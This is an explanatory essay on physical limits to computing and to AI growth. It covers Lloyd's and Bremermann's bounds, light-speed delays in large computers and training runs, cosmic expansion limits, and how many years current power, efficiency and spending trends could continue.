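A machine that performs its steps one after another has a much lower limit. Gorelik (2009) points out in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* that Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. A step must last at least h/Mc² for a processor of mass M, and at least as long as light takes to cross it. Adding mass shortens the first of these times, but a heavier processor must also be larger to avoid becoming a black hole, so light takes longer to cross it. The shortest possible step is therefore about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, and a serial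 processor of any mass can perform at most about 10⁴³ steps per second. Lloyd's much larger totals require many bits to change at once.

### Why nobody could build Lloyd's computer

Lloyd intended his one-kilogram computer as a bound and explained why it would make a poor design. To use all its mass for computing, the machine would have to turn its matter into radiation, and he compared the result to a thermonuclear explosion. The radiation would press on its container at about 3 × 10¹⁹ pascals, which is roughly a thousand times the pressure at the centre of the Sun and more than any solid could withstand.

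The machine would also have to correct its errors and radiate away the heat produced by erasing the records of them. Lloyd calculates that, even at its enormous temperature, it could radiate this heat fast enough only if it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. At that error rate, a machine ten centimetres across would take in and give off 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and would replace its entire energy in less than a nanosecond.

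Some small devices already run at the quantum limit. In a quantum computer that stores bits in the spins of atomic nuclei, a magnetic field flips each spin in exactly the minimum time for the energy of that interaction. The device is slow because the interaction involves only a tiny part of the energy in the atoms, and nearly all the rest is in the form of mass.

Lloyd thinks the memory limit may be easier to approach than the speed limit, since no physical law prevents storing one bit per atom. His estimate of 10⁴⁰ operations per second for ordinary matter assumes a machine that computes using the electrical forces between nuclei and electrons. This machine would not explode, but it would still require control over every atom. Getting data in and out would also be slow, since reading 10²³ bits one at a time at 10¹² bits per second would take more than 3,000 years.

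### The observable universe as a computer

Lloyd extended the calculation to everything we can see in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). Light has had time to reach us from a volume of roughly c³t³, where t is the age of the universe. If the average density is ρ, this volume contains energy of about ρc²× c³t³. Dividing by ħ gives the number of operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total so far:

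ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

A density ρ of 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age t of 10¹⁰ years give about 10¹²⁰ operations. The universe is close to the critical density, at which its expansion is just fast enough to escape its own gravity, so ρ is roughly 1/Gt². The formula then simplifies to (t/t_P)², where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds.

The estimate assumes that matter has supplied most of the energy for most of the universe's history and that all of that energy goes into computing. It also leaves out factors such as 2π. With a more precise age of 13.8 billion years, the simplified formula gives 6.5 × 10¹²¹, so the exponent could be off by one or two. The matter could store about 10⁹⁰ bits. Lloyd raises this to 10¹²⁰ bits if gravity can also store information, but calculating that properly would require a quantum theory of gravity, which nobody has.

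Cao, Chen and Li (2008), in *Covariant versions of Margolus-Levitin Theorem*, redid Lloyd's calculation in a form consistent with relativity. Their total depends on how the universe has expanded, but has the same order of magnitude as his. Their method leaves out a cosmological constant, the simplest explanation of dark energy, because the theorem includes only energy above the lowest possible level.

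10¹²⁰ operations over the age of the universe is more than 10¹⁰² per second, at least a trillion times Kurzweil's figure for the universe's capacity. Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed at most 2 × 10³¹ operations. Bremermann coincidentally quoted the same figure, 10¹²⁰, for the number of possible move sequences in chess.

### Can a quantum computer do more with less energy?

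Lloyd's argument assumes that each logical operation is a change to an orthogonal state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) shows that a quantum computer need not move to an orthogonal state with each operation.

Jordan's machine performs G operations in a fixed order and has a clock that records how many it has done. The clock is a quantum system, so it can be in a combination of many readings at once. Jordan spreads it over a range of readings about as wide as the whole computation, and adds idle steps at the beginning and end so that no real operations have happened at the start. The spread-out reading then moves through the computation like a pulse.

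The machine reaches an orthogonal state only when the pulse has moved by roughly its own width, so it passes through about three orthogonal states during the whole computation, however large G is. The timing of each operation is very uncertain, but the operations happen in the right order because their timings are linked. In Jordan's worked example, there is at least an 88% chance that the machine has completed every operation when somebody reads the result.

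The theorem still holds, but Jordan's design undermines its use as a limit on logical operations. Lloyd's figure of 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ limits changes between orthogonal states. It limits operations only in machines where each operation makes such a change, as in ordinary computers.

Jordan's result does not make computing power infinite. In his first design, energy falls as 1/G² and speed falls as 1/G, where G is the length of the computation. A longer computation therefore does more operations per second for each joule, but fewer operations per second overall. A second design keeps the speed constant. For the speed to rise without limit, the forces between the parts would also have to grow with G. Jordan leaves open whether another design could avoid this and whether noise would ruin the computation, but he thinks unlimited speed is unlikely.

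Jordan also derives a limit that does not depend on energy. Two parts of a computer cannot work together in less time than a signal takes to travel between them. If neighbouring atoms are 10⁻¹⁰ metres apart, light needs 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds to cross the gap, so each atom can take part in about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A kilogram with 10²⁵ atoms could then perform about 3 × 10⁴³ operations per second, which is 3,000 times Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter but still finite. Denser packing would raise this limit, but Jordan doubts that the argument holds at densities where gravity becomes important, because distance may no longer have its ordinary meaning there.

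### Machines that finish an endless calculation

Some theorists have asked whether a machine could complete infinitely many steps and so answer questions that no ordinary computer can, an ability they call hypercomputation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A machine that could complete infinitely many steps would solve this problem by running the program in question and checking whether it had stopped.

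One hypothetical machine takes half a second for its first step, a quarter for its second, an eighth for its third and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps within one second. Yudkowsky's series of doublings follows the same mathematics, but there faster research shortens the time between doublings.

The quantum limits would stop this machine early. Its 143rd step would last 9 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. Changing the machine to an orthogonal state in that time would take at least 1.8 billion joules, about the energy released by 440 kilograms of TNT. Light would also have to cross the working part during the step, so the part could be no wider than 2.7 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. A black hole with that much energy has a radius of about 3 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so the part would collapse into one. Jordan's trick might reduce the energy, but the parts would still have to shrink without limit for signals to cross them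 in time.

The other proposal uses an ordinary computer that runs forever and an observer for whom that takes only a finite time. General relativity has solutions that allow this, called Malament-Hogarth spacetimes after the philosophers David Malament and Mark Hogarth. The best-known example is the idealised rotating black hole, which has a second horizon inside the outer one. The computer stays outside and sends a signal if the program stops. A traveller who falls in would reach the inner horizon after a finite time on their own clock, and by then would have received every signal the outside world ever sends. If none had come from the computer, the program would run forever.

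For this to work, the computer must run forever, and it may need unlimited memory. Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that a finite store of energy could support endless thought if the thinkers slowed down as the universe cooled. But astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and if this continues, space will eventually stop cooling. The black hole must also last forever, but physicists expect black holes to evaporate, which would take around 10⁶⁷ years for one with the mass of the Sun.

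The traveller would probably die before reading the answer. Radiation falling in from outside gains energy without limit as it approaches the inner horizon, and most physicists expect it to destroy the horizon and anyone near it. The idealised solution leaves this radiation out. Even if the scheme worked, the computer would still perform only a finite number of operations per second by its own clock.

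## What the speed of light does to large computers and to expansion

No signal inside a computer can travel faster than light, which covers about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3 GHz clock. In a large enough machine, the parts finish many steps before a signal can pass between them. A civilisation that wants more matter and energy for its computers also cannot travel to them faster than light.

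### Parallel work and dependent steps

The table gives the time light takes to cross machines of various sizes. The last column shows how often a calculation could advance if every step needed a result from the far side of the machine.

| Machine | Width | Crossing time | Cycles at 3 GHz | Dependent steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 3 cm | 0.1 nanoseconds | 0.3 | 10 billion per second |
| Data centre | 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 10,000 | 300,000 per second |
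| Computer the size of the Earth | 12,700 km | 0.042 seconds | 130 million | 24 per second |
| Larger planet-sized computer | 18,000 km | 0.06 seconds | 180 million | 17 per second |
| Swarm around the Sun at 1 au | 300 million km | 17 minutes | 3 trillion | one every 17 minutes |

Real signals are slower. Light in a glass fibre, for example, travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space.

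A larger machine can do more work in parallel, but the added parts cannot speed up a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. A weather simulation, for example, can calculate thousands of regions at once, but it cannot calculate the weather at two o'clock until it has the results for one o'clock.

If a share s of a job consists of steps that must follow one another, N processors can run the job at most 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one. This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If s is 1%, a thousand processors give at most a 91-fold speed-up, and infinitely many would give at most a 100-fold one.

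Amdahl's law doesn't account for distance, so it overestimates how fast large machines can run. If the dependent steps need results from different parts of the machine, making it larger slows them down. For this reason, Lloyd thought that compact computers suit serial work, while those with their energy spread evenly over a larger volume suit parallel work.

### Planet-sized computers

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, Sandberg (1999) worked out what constrains very large computers. He measured delay as the time a signal takes to cross a machine divided by the time its parts take for one step. This ratio is about 1 for the human brain, because nerve signals take roughly a millisecond to cross it and neurons take about as long to fire. He put the ratio at 0.001 to 0.01 for the microprocessors of 1999. It is 0.3 for the 3 cm chip in the table.

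Packing the parts together shortens the delays but makes the heat harder to remove. A solid ball of radius r that releases P watts per cubic metre produces (4/3)πr³P watts in total. At temperature T its surface can radiate at most 4πr²σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant. The largest possible radius is therefore

r = 3σT⁴/P.

A ball releasing one kilowatt of heat per cubic metre could have a radius of at most 170 metres at 1,000 K, around the temperature where Sandberg expected molecular machinery to fail, and at most 22 metres at 600 K. Separate radiators, or gaps between the parts, would add surface but also lengthen the delays between them.

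Gravity also limits the size of a computer. Sandberg estimates that a solid diamond ball with a radius of more than about 9,760 kilometres would collapse under its own weight. A ball half as dense could be twice as wide and contain four times the mass, but signals would take twice as long to cross it.

His design for a planet-sized computer, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. Its circuits switch in a picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Light travels 0.3 millimetres in that time, so he made each processing node 0.3 millimetres wide. A signal from the centre takes 0.03 seconds to reach the surface, which is 30 billion switching times. The long-distance connections would fill almost the entire interior and leave the nodes in a surface layer 1,350 metres thick. (Sandberg counts 5 × 10³⁷ nodes, but his own dimensions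 leave room for only about 5 × 10²⁸. The slip doesn't affect the delays.)

Zeus would run at 4 K, where errors caused by heat almost vanish. At that temperature it could shed only about 10 gigawatts of heat, roughly the power the world's AI chips need now, so nearly all its operations would have to be reversible. Another of Sandberg's designs, Uranos, is a swarm of computers around a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance. By his figures, it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second as Zeus, but a message between two of its parts would take 11 minutes on average.

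A huge computer could still be useful despite such delays. Sandberg points out that the brain as a whole takes hundreds of milliseconds to act, but that people still react quickly because smaller, faster systems handle most perception and movement. A planet-sized machine could likewise do most of its work in local clusters.

The delays do limit how fast a single mind could think. Sandberg calculates that a mind running at human speed could extend over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays slowed it. At a million times human speed, it would have to fit within 30 metres. In Yudkowsky's series of ever-faster researchers, every doubling of speed halves this distance, so after 30 doublings it would be about 3 centimetres.

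A machine whose speed is already limited by the time light takes to cross it would have to halve its width each time its speed doubled. Its surface area would shrink to a quarter while its power use doubled, so each square metre would have to shed eight times as much heat. More efficient operations could offset the extra heat for a while, but infinitely many doublings would require a machine with zero width.

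### Training an AI model in a fixed time

Training an AI model is a series of steps, each of which depends on the one before. The computer processes a batch of text, works out how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), adjusts them, and starts the next batch with the new values. Within each update, the data must also pass through the model's layers in order, first forwards and then backwards.

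Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how much computing this chain allows in three months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* gives a simple version. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications in each direction, so a model with L layers needs 4L of them in sequence for every update. If each takes at least a time τ, including passing the result between chips, an update takes at least 4Lτ. With 120 layers and a τ of nine microseconds, that is 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion updates fit in three months.

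The calculation assumes batches of four million tokens (words or parts of words) and 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. The largest model that can be trained in three months has about 400 trillion parameters and takes 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding more chips does not raise this limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected efficiency to start falling much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic.

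Light can travel 2.7 kilometres during a delay of nine microseconds, so inside a data centre most of that delay comes from the chips, switches and software. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph thought engineers might reduce it tenfold. The limit on computing varies with the inverse square of the delay, so this would allow 100 times as much computing. Distance would limit further cuts, since light travels only 270 metres in 0.9 microseconds.

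By the same formula, a planet-sized computer would be poorly suited to this kind of training. If every multiplication had to wait for a signal to cross a computer as wide as the Earth, the computer could perform less than 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over 500 times as much.

Grok 4's training compute is a factor of 40,000 below the 2024 latency limit. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, training runs would reach the limit in six or seven years. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* finds that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit, will probably be feasible by the end of the decade.

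The limit depends heavily on batch size, because larger batches mean fewer updates. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a batch of 63 million tokens for DeepSeek v3. If batches of that size worked equally well in the 2024 calculation, the limit would rise about 250-fold, to 5 × 10³³ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic assumptions gave 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year. The 2024 figure therefore describes only one way of training models. *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still cites both the latency limit and the earlier fall in efficiency.

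Batches cannot grow indefinitely, because adding text beyond a critical batch size barely improves each update. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) reports that the relation between batch size and the number of updates needed depends on the amount of training text, but hardly on model size. A shortage of new text could therefore limit batch size.

The most recent estimate of training time concerns a shortage of training text. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same text and found that small batches worked best. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did best with about 262,000 tokens per batch. Min extrapolates that a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion different tokens could need more than 20 years of training to approach its best result.

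That is a long way to extrapolate, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. A company with a deadline would also use larger batches and accept a somewhat worse model. But Min found that even with a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer chips sometimes gave a better model than a large batch on more chips.

Distant data centres can train a model together if they exchange results less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each site makes up to 500 updates by itself before the sites combine their changes. This reduces the model's quality only slightly, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing power as one site to get the same result.

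### Expansion at the speed of light

A civilisation that has used up the resources around it has to travel to find more. If it expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, then after a time t it has reached a sphere of radius ct. If each unit of volume can support at most D operations per second, the computing power of this territory cannot exceed

(4/3)πDc³t³.

The bound grows with the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t. After 100 years of expansion, the rate is 3% a year, and after 1,000 years it is 0.3%. An exponential keeps the same growth rate forever, so it eventually overtakes the cube.

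Suppose that a civilisation uses the whole output of one star and doubles its power use every year. After about 37 years it would need the output of 10¹¹ stars, roughly as many as our galaxy contains. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, and light travels only 37 light years in that time. Our part of the galaxy has about one star per 250 cubic light years, so a sphere with a radius of 37 light years contains fewer than 1,000 stars. If the civilisation started at the Sun, the doubling would fail in the first year, because the second star it needed would be more than four light years away.

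Light from the Sun takes about 76,000 years to reach the far edge of the galaxy. Expanding from one star to 10¹¹ in that time would mean doubling the number of stars reached every 2,100 years on average.

Slower exponential growth can continue for longer before the speed of light limits it. Murphy assumes that energy use grows tenfold every century. At that rate, a civilisation already using all of the Sun's output would need five million stars after about 670 years, and its demand would then outgrow the supply it could reach by expanding at the speed of light. If its power use doubled only once every 1,000 years, this would happen after about 40,000 years.

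These dates assume that stars are as common everywhere as they are near the Sun, but most of the galaxy's stars lie in a disc a thousand or so light years thick. Over longer distances, the number of stars within reach therefore grows roughly with the square of time. Real ships would also be slower than light. At a tenth of its speed, they would reach a thousandth of the volume in the same time.

### The cosmic horizon

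Over billions of years, the bound becomes a fixed limit. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, distances between groups of galaxies will eventually grow exponentially, as e^(Ht), where H is a constant. A ship travelling at almost the speed of light covers about c dt in each short interval dt, but the space it crosses has stretched since it left. On a map drawn with today's distances, it advances by only c·e^(−Ht) dt.

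Adding this up over all future time gives c/H. By current measurements, 1/H is about 17 billion years, so a ship that leaves now can never reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away today.

The matter within that distance is finite. Ordinary matter has an average density of about 4 × 10⁻²⁸ kilograms per cubic metre, so the region contains about 7 × 10⁵¹ kilograms of it, or 3.5 × 10²¹ times the mass of the Sun. A civilisation that started with one solar mass could double the matter it used only about 72 times, however long it lasted. If it could also compute with dark matter, it would gain fewer than three doublings.

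Colonies in different groups of galaxies would eventually lose contact as well. Gravity holds our galaxy and its nearest neighbours together, but the expansion of the universe will carry separate groups too far apart for any signal to cross between them. Each group could go on computing but could not combine its results with the others'.

Nobody knows whether dark energy, the presumed cause of the acceleration, will stay constant. If it faded, the horizon could disappear, and the amount of reachable matter could grow without limit. That amount would still be finite at any given time, and it would grow more slowly than the cube of time because matter thins out as the universe expands.

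### Why better hardware does not remove the bound

The expansion bound depends less than other limits on how a computer works or where it is. Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit in principle, and computers in space don't heat the Earth. The expansion bound assumes only that nothing travels faster than light and that a given volume can perform finitely many operations per second. Lloyd's limit on operations per kilogram is one reason to believe the second assumption.

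Better hardware raises D, but the bound still grows only with the cube of time, so exponential growth eventually exceeds it. Multiplying D by a million delays the crossing by about 20 doublings. Hyperbolic growth must also cross the bound before its singularity, because the bound is still finite on that date. The expansion bound therefore rules out both endless exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity, whatever the hardware. It does not apply to operations per dollar or software efficiency, and it will hardly matter while people use only a tiny share of the Sun's output.

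Sandberg discusses two speculative ways around these assumptions. One is a wormhole, a tunnel between distant parts of space that would let a traveller arrive sooner than light taking the ordinary route. General relativity allows wormholes, but keeping one open would take negative energy, and nobody knows whether enough of it can exist.

The physicist Frank Tipler proposed the other, in which computing becomes infinite at a finite date. He supposed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse unevenly, and that a civilisation could draw energy from the collapse. If t is the time left before the end, the available energy would grow as 1/t. The temperature, which sets the energy needed to erase a bit, would rise only as 1/t^(1/3). The total number of bits the civilisation could process would therefore grow as 1/t^(2/3), which becomes infinite when t reaches zero. The energy in each cubic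 metre would also grow without limit, so the second assumption would fail. But Tipler's scheme needs a universe that collapses, and the accelerating expansion suggests that ours will not. Even in a collapsing universe, unknown effects of quantum gravity might stop the process.

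## How long growth could continue before reaching the limits

Growth at a constant yearly rate reaches any finite ceiling after a time that is easy to calculate:

years left = log(ceiling / present value) / log(yearly growth factor).

The growth factor is 1.17 for a quantity that grows 17% a year and 2 for one that doubles every year. The logarithms can have any base, as long as it is the same for both.

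Because the formula uses the logarithm of the ceiling, even a large error in the ceiling changes the answer only modestly. A ceiling a million times higher leaves room for only about 20 more doublings, which would take 20 years with annual doubling or 88 years with 17% annual growth.

### Years of growth left in power

The table applies the formula to the world's data centres, which drew 55 gigawatts on average in 2025. At a factor of 2.0 each doubling takes a year, so the second column also gives the number of doublings.

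| Ceiling | Years at a factor of 2.0 | Years at 17% a year | Years at 12% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity supply, 2025 | 6 | 27 | 37 |
| World energy use, all sources | 9 | 38 | 52 |
| 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 14 | 64 | 88 |
| All the sunlight the Earth absorbs | 21 | 93 | 129 |
| The Sun's whole output | 53 | 232 | 322 |

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives the factor of 2.0, based on a trend fitted to the power needs of 57 machines. Each machine ranked among the world's ten fastest AI supercomputers when it started up between 2019 and 2025. The 17% is the growth in data centres' electricity use from 2024 to 2025. The 12% is the average yearly growth over the five years to 2024, from the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*.

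The fastest rate is for the largest machines, but the table applies it to all data centres together. Starting from the largest machine instead would not change the results much. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, at about 300 megawatts, and it would need only seven or eight doublings to draw 55 gigawatts by itself.

The growth rate matters far more than the starting point. Pilz and colleagues' 90% confidence interval for the yearly growth factor is 1.6 to 2.2, so matching absorbed sunlight would take between 18 and 31 years. An error of a factor of ten in the amount of sunlight would move the date by just over three years.

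These figures are meant to test whether the trends can continue, and they are not forecasts. At a factor of 2.0, data centres would use the world's entire electricity supply in 2031, which nobody expects. The IEA's central projection for 2030 implies growth of only 14% a year. The first row shows that power use across all data centres cannot double every year for even six more years unless the electricity supply also grows enormously.

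The formula assumes a constant growth rate. Superexponential growth needs the same number of doublings to reach a given ceiling but completes them sooner. In Yudkowsky's series of ever-shorter doublings, the 21st would finish about one minute before the singularity. If data centres' power use followed that series, it would rise from the power of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs to the Sun's whole output within that minute.

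### Years of growth left in efficiency

More efficient chips can raise computing power without using more electricity. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading AI supercomputers performed 34% more operations per joule each year. Ho and colleagues cite a slower trend for graphics processors, whose efficiency doubled every 2.7 years over about 15 years.

The next table shows how much improvement remains over Nvidia's H100, counting years from the chip's release in 2022. The ceilings come from the earlier estimates for ordinary transistors and for the Landauer limit, and all are for 16-bit operations.

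| Ceiling on operations per joule | Room above the H100 | Years at 1.34 a year | Years at one doubling per 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CMOS transistors, central estimate | 207-fold | 18 | 21 |
| Ordinary CMOS transistors, high estimate | 1,000-fold | 24 | 27 |
| Landauer limit, 4,800 bits erased per FLOP | 51,000-fold | 37 | 42 |
| Landauer limit, 480 bits erased per FLOP | 510,000-fold | 45 | 51 |
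| Illustrative reversible machine | 800 million-fold | 70 | 80 |

On the central estimate, ordinary transistors would stop improving in the early 2040s. The last row is for the imaginary reversible computer from the discussion of the Landauer limit. That computer used 1/16,000 of kT ln 2 per step, and we assume here that each step replaces one erasure. Even this computer would add only about 35 years to the time allowed by the Landauer limit in the third row.

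Almost all of the efficiency gain that Pilz and colleagues measured came from better chips. Cooling and power conversion improved by less than 5% a year, and they already use so little of the electricity that further improvements cannot save much more.

The years in the two tables cannot be added together, because power and efficiency grow at the same time. If power doubled every year and efficiency grew by 34% a year, ordinary transistors would reach their efficiency limit shortly before data centres used as much power as the Earth absorbs from sunlight.

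Once efficiency stops improving, computing power can grow only as fast as the electricity supply. The slowdown would be mild for machines whose electricity use doubles every year, but severe for data centres as a whole. If data centres' electricity use grows 17% a year and their efficiency 34%, their computing power doubles about every 18 months. Without the efficiency gains, it would double every four and a half years.

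### Krauss and Starkman's 600 years

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the physicists Krauss and Starkman asked how long Moore's law could last for any civilisation, whatever its technology. They calculated the total energy a civilisation could ever collect in a universe whose expansion keeps accelerating, and then how many bits it could process with that energy.

One estimate is based on hypothetical self-replicating machines that spread outwards at nearly the speed of light, turn the matter they find into radiation and beam it home. The radiation has to make the return journey, so the machines can usefully go only half as far as the cosmic horizon. They can therefore draw on an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and because space expands, only about an eighth of the energy in that volume arrives home. A civilisation using these machines would collect about a sixty-fourth of the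 energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The horizon gives off faint radiation, which will keep space from cooling below about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, kT ln 2 is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. Dividing the energy by this figure gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the whole future.

Krauss and Starkman also considered computers that use matter where they find it and send home only their results. This avoids the energy loss on the return journey, but each computer has to finish before the expansion of the universe carries it out of contact. The total is about a sixth of the first. This calculation uses the Margolus-Levitin theorem, so it also covers reversible machines.

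"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. The paper doesn't show how it gets this figure from its limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, but reaching that limit from a single bit would take about 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months per doubling. Lloyd estimates that computers had already performed 2 × 10³¹ operations by about 2001. Starting from that total, and counting one bit per operation, reaching the limit would take about 295 doublings, or about 440 years.

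Both figures are very generous. Collecting the energy would take billions of years, and the speed of light would end growth at this pace long before 600 years had passed. Even without these obstacles, all the energy that a civilisation could ever collect would support Moore's law for only 600 years.

### The shortages of 2026

People building data centres meet other obstacles long before any of these limits, starting with the connection to the grid. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, the IEA puts the capacity of the world's data centres at 120 gigawatts and expects another 120 by the end of the decade. Capacity is more than double the average draw of 55 gigawatts, partly because operators reserve large connections and then fill their buildings gradually. Renewable power plants take one to five years to build, about as long as some large data centres,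 but new transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more electricity than the grids there can supply at their peak. The IEA does not expect developers to build all of them.

On-site gas plants avoid the wait for a grid connection, and the IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of them could supply data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of the American projects that the agency tracks by satellite.

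Chips are scarce as well. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data quickly. The IEA expects the current shortage of this memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Factories that package processors and memory together are also short of capacity.

The number of processors may be less of a problem. Pilz and colleagues calculate that the leading AI supercomputer would need two million chips in 2030 if trends continued. That would be between 1% and 27% of the world's output that year, depending on how fast chip production grows. They considered power the harder problem, because the machine would need nine gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. A company could instead divide the work between several sites.

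Money is the remaining constraint. Five technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expected them to spend 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. It says data centres have become too expensive for companies to pay for from their own funds, so the pace of building now depends on what investors expect to earn.

By the same formula, if this spending kept growing by 75% a year, it would equal the present output of the world economy, a little over $100 trillion a year, in about nine years. Data centres' power use would take longer than that to reach even 1% of absorbed sunlight at the fastest rate in the table. Long before then, investors would want evidence that the machines earned enough to justify the cost.

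AI data centres have been built quickly. The IEA tracks 93 large ones by satellite, and their capacity grew from under two gigawatts to 17 in two years. Finishing them all would bring the total to about 50 gigawatts, which is only one and a half more doublings, so growth at the recent pace would need many new sites almost immediately.

### Physical ceilings and the speed of building

Companies can relieve the shortages with time and money, for example by paying for a new transmission line or a memory factory, but they can't change physical limits such as the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is kT ln 2 at temperature T.

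In the formula, physics sets the ceiling, while construction and cost determine the growth factor. Lloyd made the same distinction when he called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Nothing in physics requires computing power to double every two years, or to keep growing until it reaches a ceiling.

Exponential growth in computing needs exponential growth in construction. The IEA expects the industry to add 120 gigawatts by the end of the decade, or about 30 gigawatts a year. At that constant rate, it would take four million years to match the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. With growth of 17% a year, it would take 93 years, but by then builders would have to add about 20 million gigawatts a year.

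Some forecasters therefore think that growth on such a scale would require machines that build more machines. If AI-directed robots could run mines, factories and power stations and build more robots, the capacity to build would grow exponentially. This scenario is called an industrial explosion.

The growth factor would then depend on how long a set of robots and factories took to build a second set. If each doubling took a year and the power supply doubled too, the 2.0 column of the table would apply, and growth from 55 gigawatts to the Sun's output would take 53 years. If each doubling took five years, that growth would take 263 years.

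No present factory can copy itself, and nobody has measured how long copying would take. The copying time would have a minimum, as the generation times of other feedback loops do. An industrial explosion would therefore grow exponentially in the long run, however fast it grew at first, until it reached the limits on power and heat.

### Why better software also has a limit

Software might seem to offer a way around these limits, because a program that gets the same result with half as many operations doubles effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) without new chips or more electricity.

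But any given machine has a best possible program for each task. A computer with finite memory can hold only finitely many different programs. If they can be scored on the task, at least one has the highest score, and no further software work can improve on it.

Sorting is an example. A program that puts 1,000 names in order by comparing two at a time would need 499,500 comparisons to check every possible pair. Merge sort, a standard method, never needs more than 8,977, which makes it 56 times as efficient. The names can start in any of 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 orders, and each comparison has two possible results, so n comparisons can tell at most 2ⁿ orders apart. No program that compares two names at a time can therefore guarantee success with fewer than 8,530 comparisons, so a better method could reduce merge sort's maximum by at most 5%.

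Programmers rarely know the limit for harder tasks. For example, nobody can calculate the fewest operations needed to train a machine to do scientific research, so estimates of the distance to that limit must rely on comparisons and guesses.

### Forethought's estimate, loop by loop

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) is the most direct attempt to add up the remaining room for growth. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes it as a rough note. The note divides AI progress into three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, and direct robots that produce more chips. The estimates leave out laws, safety checks and other human constraints.

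The software estimate starts from human learning, which takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime. The note assumes that a future model trained with 10²⁹ FLOP would, once trained, get as much out of each operation as a person does. People would then be 100,000 times as efficient at learning as the model, so software efficiency could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

The brain is probably not the most efficient learner possible. It learns from little data for its size, spends much of its time on things irrelevant to any one job, and must work within the constraints of living tissue. The note adds another four to ten orders of magnitude for these reasons, which brings the total to between nine and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

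For chip design, the note uses Ho and colleagues' estimate that ordinary transistors could improve by two orders of magnitude. The Landauer limit would allow 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule if one 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, as the note assumes. That is about six and a half orders of magnitude above today's level of about 10¹³, and reversible computing could go further.

Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. Scaling Ho and colleagues' range for 4-bit operations up to 8 bits gives 120 to 12,000 erasures per operation, which reduces the room for improvement by one to three orders of magnitude.

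The note estimates that AI uses 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that this share could rise 100-fold. It adds that solar power on Earth could increase the energy people capture by a factor of about 3,000. Together, these increases would allow chip production to grow by five orders of magnitude, and collecting all the Sun's light would add nine more.

The figure for solar power on Earth is also generous. Three thousand times the world's present energy use is about 6 × 10¹⁶ watts, which panels with 20% efficiency could not supply even if they covered the whole planet. Correcting this would reduce the total by less than one order of magnitude.

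The software loop alone gives 12 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute, and the software and chip design loops together give 18. Adding chip production brings the total to 23 on Earth, or 32 using all the Sun's light.

More than half of the total for Earth comes from software, the least certain of the three loops. The software figure depends on how far a perfect learning algorithm would surpass the brain, whereas the power supply and the Landauer limit follow from measured constants.

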